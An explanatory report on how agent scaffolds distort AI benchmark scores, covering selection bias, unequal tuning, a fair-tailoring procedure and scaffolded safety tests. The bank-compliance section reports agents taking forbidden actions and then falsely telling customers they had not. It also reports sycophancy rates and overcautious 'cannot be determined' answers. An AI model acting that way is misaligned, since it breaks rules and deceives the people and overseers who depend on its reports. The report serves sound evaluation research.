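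For a company that has to answer thousands of similar questions, it makes no difference whether the code or the model gets them right. But 0.91 measures the builder, the code and GPT-5.4-mini together, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4-mini itself is good at working out what people believe.

### Picking the best of several scores

Gundlach and colleagues say that leaderboard maintainers who want to know a model's maximum ability should run it in several scaffolds and take the best result. This is reasonable if the scores are precise, but if they are noisy, the best score will usually be too high.

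Suppose model A solves 50% of tasks on average in each of three scaffolds, so that none is better than the others. Because of chance, a single run gives 47%, 50% or 53%, each with probability 1/3. The best of the three scores is 53% unless all three runs miss it, which has a probability of (2/3)<sup>3</sup> = 8/27. It is 47% only if all three runs are that low, with a probability of 1/27. The average best score is therefore

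(19 × 53 + 7 × 50 + 1 × 47)/27 = 52.

Suppose model B solves 51% on average and runs once, in one scaffold. B is one point better than A, but A's published score will average one point higher than B's. With ten scaffolds to pick from, A's best score would average almost 53%. A second run of A's winning scaffold would average 50%, so the second run's score is the one to publish.

Harness-Bench shows the same pattern. OpenCode has the highest average score across the ten models on the general tasks, 67.4. Picking each model's best scaffold after seeing all the scores raises the average to 68.4, an apparent gain of one point. Nearly all of this gain disappeared when Yao and colleagues picked scaffolds using some tasks and tested those picks on others. Using fewer tasks makes the picks less accurate, which may also explain part of the drop.

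Some published results contain this kind of selection. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game, which gave a result of 98.98%. To their credit, they fixed this rule in advance and disclosed it. But keeping the higher of two scores would help even if Fable 5 were no better than Opus 4.8, and a user facing a new game has no official score for deciding whether to rerun it.

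### Unequal effort

A score from a tailored scaffold can be accurate and still mislead when used to compare models. If one team spends a month on its scaffold and another spends an afternoon, the difference between their models' scores will partly reflect the extra time.

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score because it found the result puzzling, and it had engineers who knew how its API handles reasoning. A smaller developer may not have the staff to do the same. The Decoder covered the result as a claim that Sol beats Claude Opus 5, but Sol's 38.3% came from OpenAI's own setup on the public games, while Opus 5's official 30.16% came from the standard setup on unpublished games. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of API that lacked some features, which would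 have made the standard setup less neutral than it looked.

A scaffold can be tailored to Opus 5 too. Strands Agents reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its scaffold. Outsiders can normally run only the public games, so this score isn't directly comparable with the official 30.16% either. But it makes Sol's 8-point lead over Opus 5 look like a result of who had tuned a scaffold by July.

Mixing setups also exaggerates progress over time. ARC Prize's results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a rise of 92 points. The first is a standard score, while the second matches the adapter result. With the standard setup for both, the score still rose 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, but OpenAI's announcement relied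 on the higher one.

Model developers have an advantage in tailoring scaffolds that equal spending wouldn't remove. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and also change Claude Code to suit Claude. They speculate that this could make Claude models work less well in other companies' scaffolds. A company that tailors a scaffold to one model should therefore expect to retest it when the model's next version comes out.

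### A procedure for fair tailoring

A test that allows tailoring can deal with most of these problems by fixing the order of the work:

1. Choose a common scaffold and set aside the final tasks before any tuning starts.
2. Give every model the same tuning budget, and keep a record of every scaffold tried.
3. Choose each model's scaffold on separate tasks, with reruns, and keep the common one unless another is clearly better.
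4. Stop making changes, then run both the common and the chosen scaffold several times on the final tasks.
5. Publish both scores with their uncertainty, their running costs and the amount spent on tuning.

The third step needs many tasks. Liu and Han calculate that even a large difference between two scaffolds is easy to miss on 45 coding tasks, so a choice based on so few would be mostly luck. The final tasks should also include some kinds of work that the tuning tasks did not. Otherwise a scaffold can pass by fitting the benchmark's general style, which ARC Prize counts as overfitting too.

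Researchers have tried most of these steps, but separately. Yao and colleagues chose scaffolds on one set of tasks and scored them on another, with one run per pairing. Qian and colleagues gave every builder the same practice questions, used a hidden test and built three scaffolds per setting. But the builders could decide how often to practice, so the effort wasn't strictly equal. ARC Prize publishes common and tailored scores and keeps its test games private, but it uses a single run and doesn't set an equal tuning budget.

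An equal budget is the hardest part to define. Practice runs cost far more with some models than with others, so a tester can equalize the money spent or the number of runs, but not both. Human engineers also differ in skill. Automatic builders could help, because a tester could use the same builder with the same budget for every model. The builder might still write better scaffolds for models from its own developer, so using builders from more than one company would be sensible.

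Reruns are the most expensive part. At maximum effort, three runs of GPT-6 Astra in each of ARC Prize's two setups would cost 3 × ($26,100 + $17,300), or about $130,000. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, and every GPT-6 Astra run in the table above exceeded that. The organizers of a benchmark this expensive could rerun a random sample of its games in both setups, which would at least show how much scores vary by chance.

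## What follows for tests of safety and compliance?

The scaffold affects how a model behaves as well as what it can do, and the same scaffold can make one model look safer and another less safe. Tests of behavior, such as whether a model flatters its users or follows a bank's rules, should therefore use the scaffold that the model will be used with. When testing for dangerous abilities, testers should look for the scaffold in which the model does best, because a weak scaffold can hide what the model can do.

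### Safety scores in four setups

The most detailed evidence on behavior comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which David Gringras of Harvard University first published in March 2026 and revised in October. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analyses in advance. Six models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered the same questions in four setups:

- In the direct setup, the model answers in a single call.
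- In the ReAct setup, it works in a loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the text of the question.
- In the critic setup, the same model reviews its first answer for unsafe, biased or false content and can revise it once.
- In the map-reduce setup, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and then combines the answers.

The questions come from four benchmarks. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias, TruthfulQA (817) tests for common misconceptions, and a third set (500) tests for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them. The last set (500) checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Six models answered each question in four setups, for a total of 2,617 × 6 × 4 = 62,808 answers. Gringras analyzed 60,112 of them. Most of the rest were sycophancy answers from the wrong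 version of Gemini, so the sycophancy results cover only five models.

On average, only map-reduce made much difference to the share of safe answers, which was 75.9% in the direct setup, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, the type of scaffold explains 0.5%, and the interaction between the two explains another 1.5%.

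These percentages make the scaffold look less important than it is. Each answer counts as either safe or unsafe, so most of the variation is between individual answers, and even a large change in the safety rate explains little of it. Suppose half the answers come from a setup with safety rate *p*<sub>1</sub> and half from one with rate *p*<sub>2</sub>. The setup then explains a share of

((*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/2)<sup>2</sup> / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

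where *p* is the average of the two rates. For the direct and map-reduce setups, this is 0.0365<sup>2</sup> / (0.7225 × 0.2775) ≈ 0.7%. Yet the same difference means one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The averages also hide opposite effects. This table shows the percentage of answers that resisted sycophancy:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change, direct to map-reduce |
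|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

Map-reduce made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama much less so, and Opus fell from first place to third. Each score covers about 500 questions, and differences this large between models would almost never arise by chance (*p* < 10<sup>−32</sup>).

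One possible cause is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's sub-questions did this for 50.4% of the questions and Llama's for 25.8%. Opus resisted sycophancy on 18.7% of the questions where this happened and 46.0% of the others. If it had scored 46.0% on every question, it would have lost only 3 points from its direct score, so the repetition could account for most of the drop. But Gringras found this pattern after the fact and did not test whether it was a cause. Opus may have repeated these details mostly on questions where it would have given in anyway. The difference in repetition rates also can't fully explain why the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. If Opus had repeated these details only as often as Llama, and its two success rates had stayed the same, it would have scored about 39%, still below its direct score.

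### How much came from the question format?

Part of the map-reduce effect comes from a change in the question. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy set are multiple-choice tests, but the calls that answered the sub-questions rarely included the answer options. In 150 traced runs, about half of which started from a question with options, only 8 of the 423 sub-question calls included them. The final call still received the whole question.

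Gringras then ran map-reduce with the options restored, on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. Across five models, the direct setup produced 854 safe answers out of 1,000, ordinary map-reduce produced 681, and map-reduce with the options restored produced 784, recovering about 60% of the loss. The share recovered varied by model, at 91% for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama. The new prompts also told the models to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped. The test did not include sycophancy questions, so it can't explain why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions on those.

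Another experiment gave five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options:

| Test | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On the sycophancy test, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus when the questions had multiple-choice options (57.1% to 42.1%), but lower when they didn't (60.0% to 75.0%). The question format can therefore reverse a ranking even when the scaffold stays the same. Some of the difference between formats may come from the grading, because a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the others.

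This experiment also included a scaffold that showed the whole question to every call. It made almost no difference to the totals. When the questions came with options, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with this scaffold and in the direct setup. Without options, they gave 837 with the scaffold and 843 in the direct setup.

In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding." The revised paper says more cautiously that the experiments can't fully separate the effect of the format from an effect on the model's reasoning. That caution seems right, since about 40% of the loss remained after the options were restored. The estimated format gap on BBQ also shrank from 16.2 points in the post to 4.8 in the revision.

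The wording of a scaffold's instructions also affects scores. Gringras tested chains of four calls that differed only in what they told the model to check. Compared with a direct answer, strong instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Strong instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 0.4 points for Opus and 18.7 for Llama. Most of the BBQ loss came from questions where the passage gave the answer but the model replied that the answer could not be determined. A lower BBQ score can therefore mean that a model has become too cautious rather than more prejudiced.

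Grading faults can also look like safety differences. In a side test of software kits for building agents, the grading program searched for a capital letter as the answer and sometimes picked up the pronoun "I" by mistake. Gringras found the fault only by reading the raw answers, and correcting it reduced the gap between two kits from 48 points to 15.

### Rules for a bank's assistant

The models in that study mostly answered questions. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested agents that could act, in a simulated bank with a 40-section rulebook based mostly on EU law. The agents could process refunds, hold payments or file reports, and the simulation never blocked a forbidden action. Four open models each handled 156 cases in five scaffolds:

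- The pipeline looks up all the relevant facts and asks the model for a list of actions.
- The tool loop lets the model look things up and act one step at a time.
- The search scaffold is the same loop, but the model has to search for the rules because they aren't in its prompt.
- The memory scaffold adds a long and harmless customer history to the loop.
- The reviewer scaffold has a second copy of the model approve or block each action and message.

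A program graded all 3,120 runs from the actions and messages. A case counts as correct if the agent neither broke a rule nor failed to do something it should have done. The table shows the percentage of correct cases:

| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Search | Memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
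| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| All four | 90.5 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 92.1 |

Qwen ranks first with the reviewer, by only one case over DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and last when it has to search for the rules, nine cases behind the next model. Its score with search is significantly lower than its scores with the pipeline and the reviewer. But the test of whether scaffold effects differ between models gives *p* = 0.07, which misses the usual 5% threshold, so the study suggests such a difference but doesn't establish it. Huyut also cites a benchmark of coding agents that found nearly the same rate of harmful violations in three scaffolds.

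The reviewer reduced the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4%, without making the agents refuse more permitted requests. It used about 1.8 times as many input tokens as the tool loop. The reviewer did not help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, probably because it was the same model and made the same mistakes with dates. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, however, the critic lowered BBQ scores by about 7.6 points on average, so a bank can't assume that a second check will help every model on every rule.

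The result also depends on whether the grader sees the agent's actions or only its messages. In about 26% of the cases with a violation, the agent took a forbidden action and then told the customer it had not. For example, an agent would cancel a loan after the deadline and then say that cancellation was no longer possible. Someone grading only the conversation would have counted this as a correct refusal. The 26% is approximate, because two language models identified these cases and the customer's scripted follow-up may have encouraged the denial. Still, a compliance test of an agent should check the record of its actions as well as its messages.

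### Changing only the system prompt

Even a small change to a scaffold can affect models differently. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical requests with each of four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Twelve of the requests left out details the model needed.

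One prompt told the model to help the user check its answer by stating its confidence and assumptions and suggesting ways to verify them. Two raters, who didn't know which prompt the model had received, scored this help from 0 to 2. On the 12 incomplete requests, this prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with every prompt. Llama-4-Scout averaged 0.50 with the verification prompt and 1.25 with the plain one, though the differences between its four averages could be chance (*p* = 0.063).

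Each of these averages comes from only 12 transcripts. Claude's improvement is too large and consistent to be luck, but the lack of any change in GPT-4o is weaker evidence. GPT-4o can evidently respond to the verification prompt at least sometimes. In an example conversation that Vishwarupe and colleagues show from outside the blinded test, it lists its assumptions and ways to check them, and earns the full 2 points.

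### Why a low ability score is only a lower bound

Some safety tests check whether a model has a dangerous skill, so its developer can decide what precautions to take. A model that succeeds has the skill, unless the success was luck or a grading error, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold. Evaluators therefore read the score as a lower bound on what the model could do with more elicitation. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trait such as sycophancy, because another scaffold can raise or lower it and its maximum isn't of interest.

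A scaffold can understate one model much more than another, so giving both models the same scaffold doesn't make the test fair. Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results show how much this can matter. These are ordinary command-line tasks, but suppose a developer had to take extra precautions with any model that solved at least half of them:

| Model | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1%, over the limit | 30.2%, under |
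| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2%, under the limit | 60.3%, over |

A test in OpenHands would lead to precautions for Claude but not GPT, and a test in PI would do the reverse. Testing both models in both scaffolds and using each model's higher score would put both over the limit. The evaluator should then rerun each model in the scaffold where it scored higher, to correct for having picked the higher score. Missing a dangerous ability may also be worse than taking an unnecessary precaution.

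### Allowing for better elicitation

An evaluator who can't try many scaffolds can estimate how much more elicitation would help and add that amount to the score. METR's guide to testing how well models act autonomously describes measuring the effect of METR's own elicitation on a separate set of tasks, to avoid tuning its scaffolds to the test. The result gives a very rough idea of how a model would perform after further work. METR warns that it may have chosen tasks whose difficulty suited the best GPT-4 agents of the time, which would exaggerate the effect.

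The same allowance may not suit every model. In the Terminal-Bench example, Claude's PI score would need an allowance of 26.9 points to match its OpenHands score, while GPT's OpenHands score would need 11.1 points to match its PI score. An evaluator who applied GPT's allowance to Claude would put Claude at about 41%, still under the limit.

After some basic elicitation, an evaluator can get a better estimate for each model by reading the failed runs and separating failures that a little more work would probably fix from those that seem to reflect a lack of skill. The 48 runs that OpenHands stopped because Kimi K3 kept sending the same malformed edit belong in the first group. The evaluator can rerun such tasks with the fault repaired, or report two scores, one that counts them as failures and one that counts them as passes. If the second score is still under the limit, the conclusion that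 the model lacks the skill is much better supported. Comparisons between models also need equal tuning, or the model that got more of it will look more dangerous.

Evaluators also have to agree on details that seem minor. In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom and a center in Singapore ran the same math benchmark on the same model, with the same style of prompt, and got different results. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the three organizations traced the discrepancy to differences in how they extracted answers and how many tokens they allowed. A rule that names only a benchmark and a model would leave both unspecified.

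Developers' policies already cover scaffolds in tests of dangerous abilities. Gringras notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy counts scaffolding, tool use and additional training as part of elicitation, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted scaffolded tests. But the benchmarks for bias, truthfulness and sycophancy in developers' published reports still mostly use direct calls. Gringras says that neither the EU's AI Act nor draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, requires developers to run such benchmarks in both question formats and in scaffolds.

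The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a chapter on safety and security. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also do so in other ways. The code therefore can't by itself require every developer to test models in the same scaffolds.
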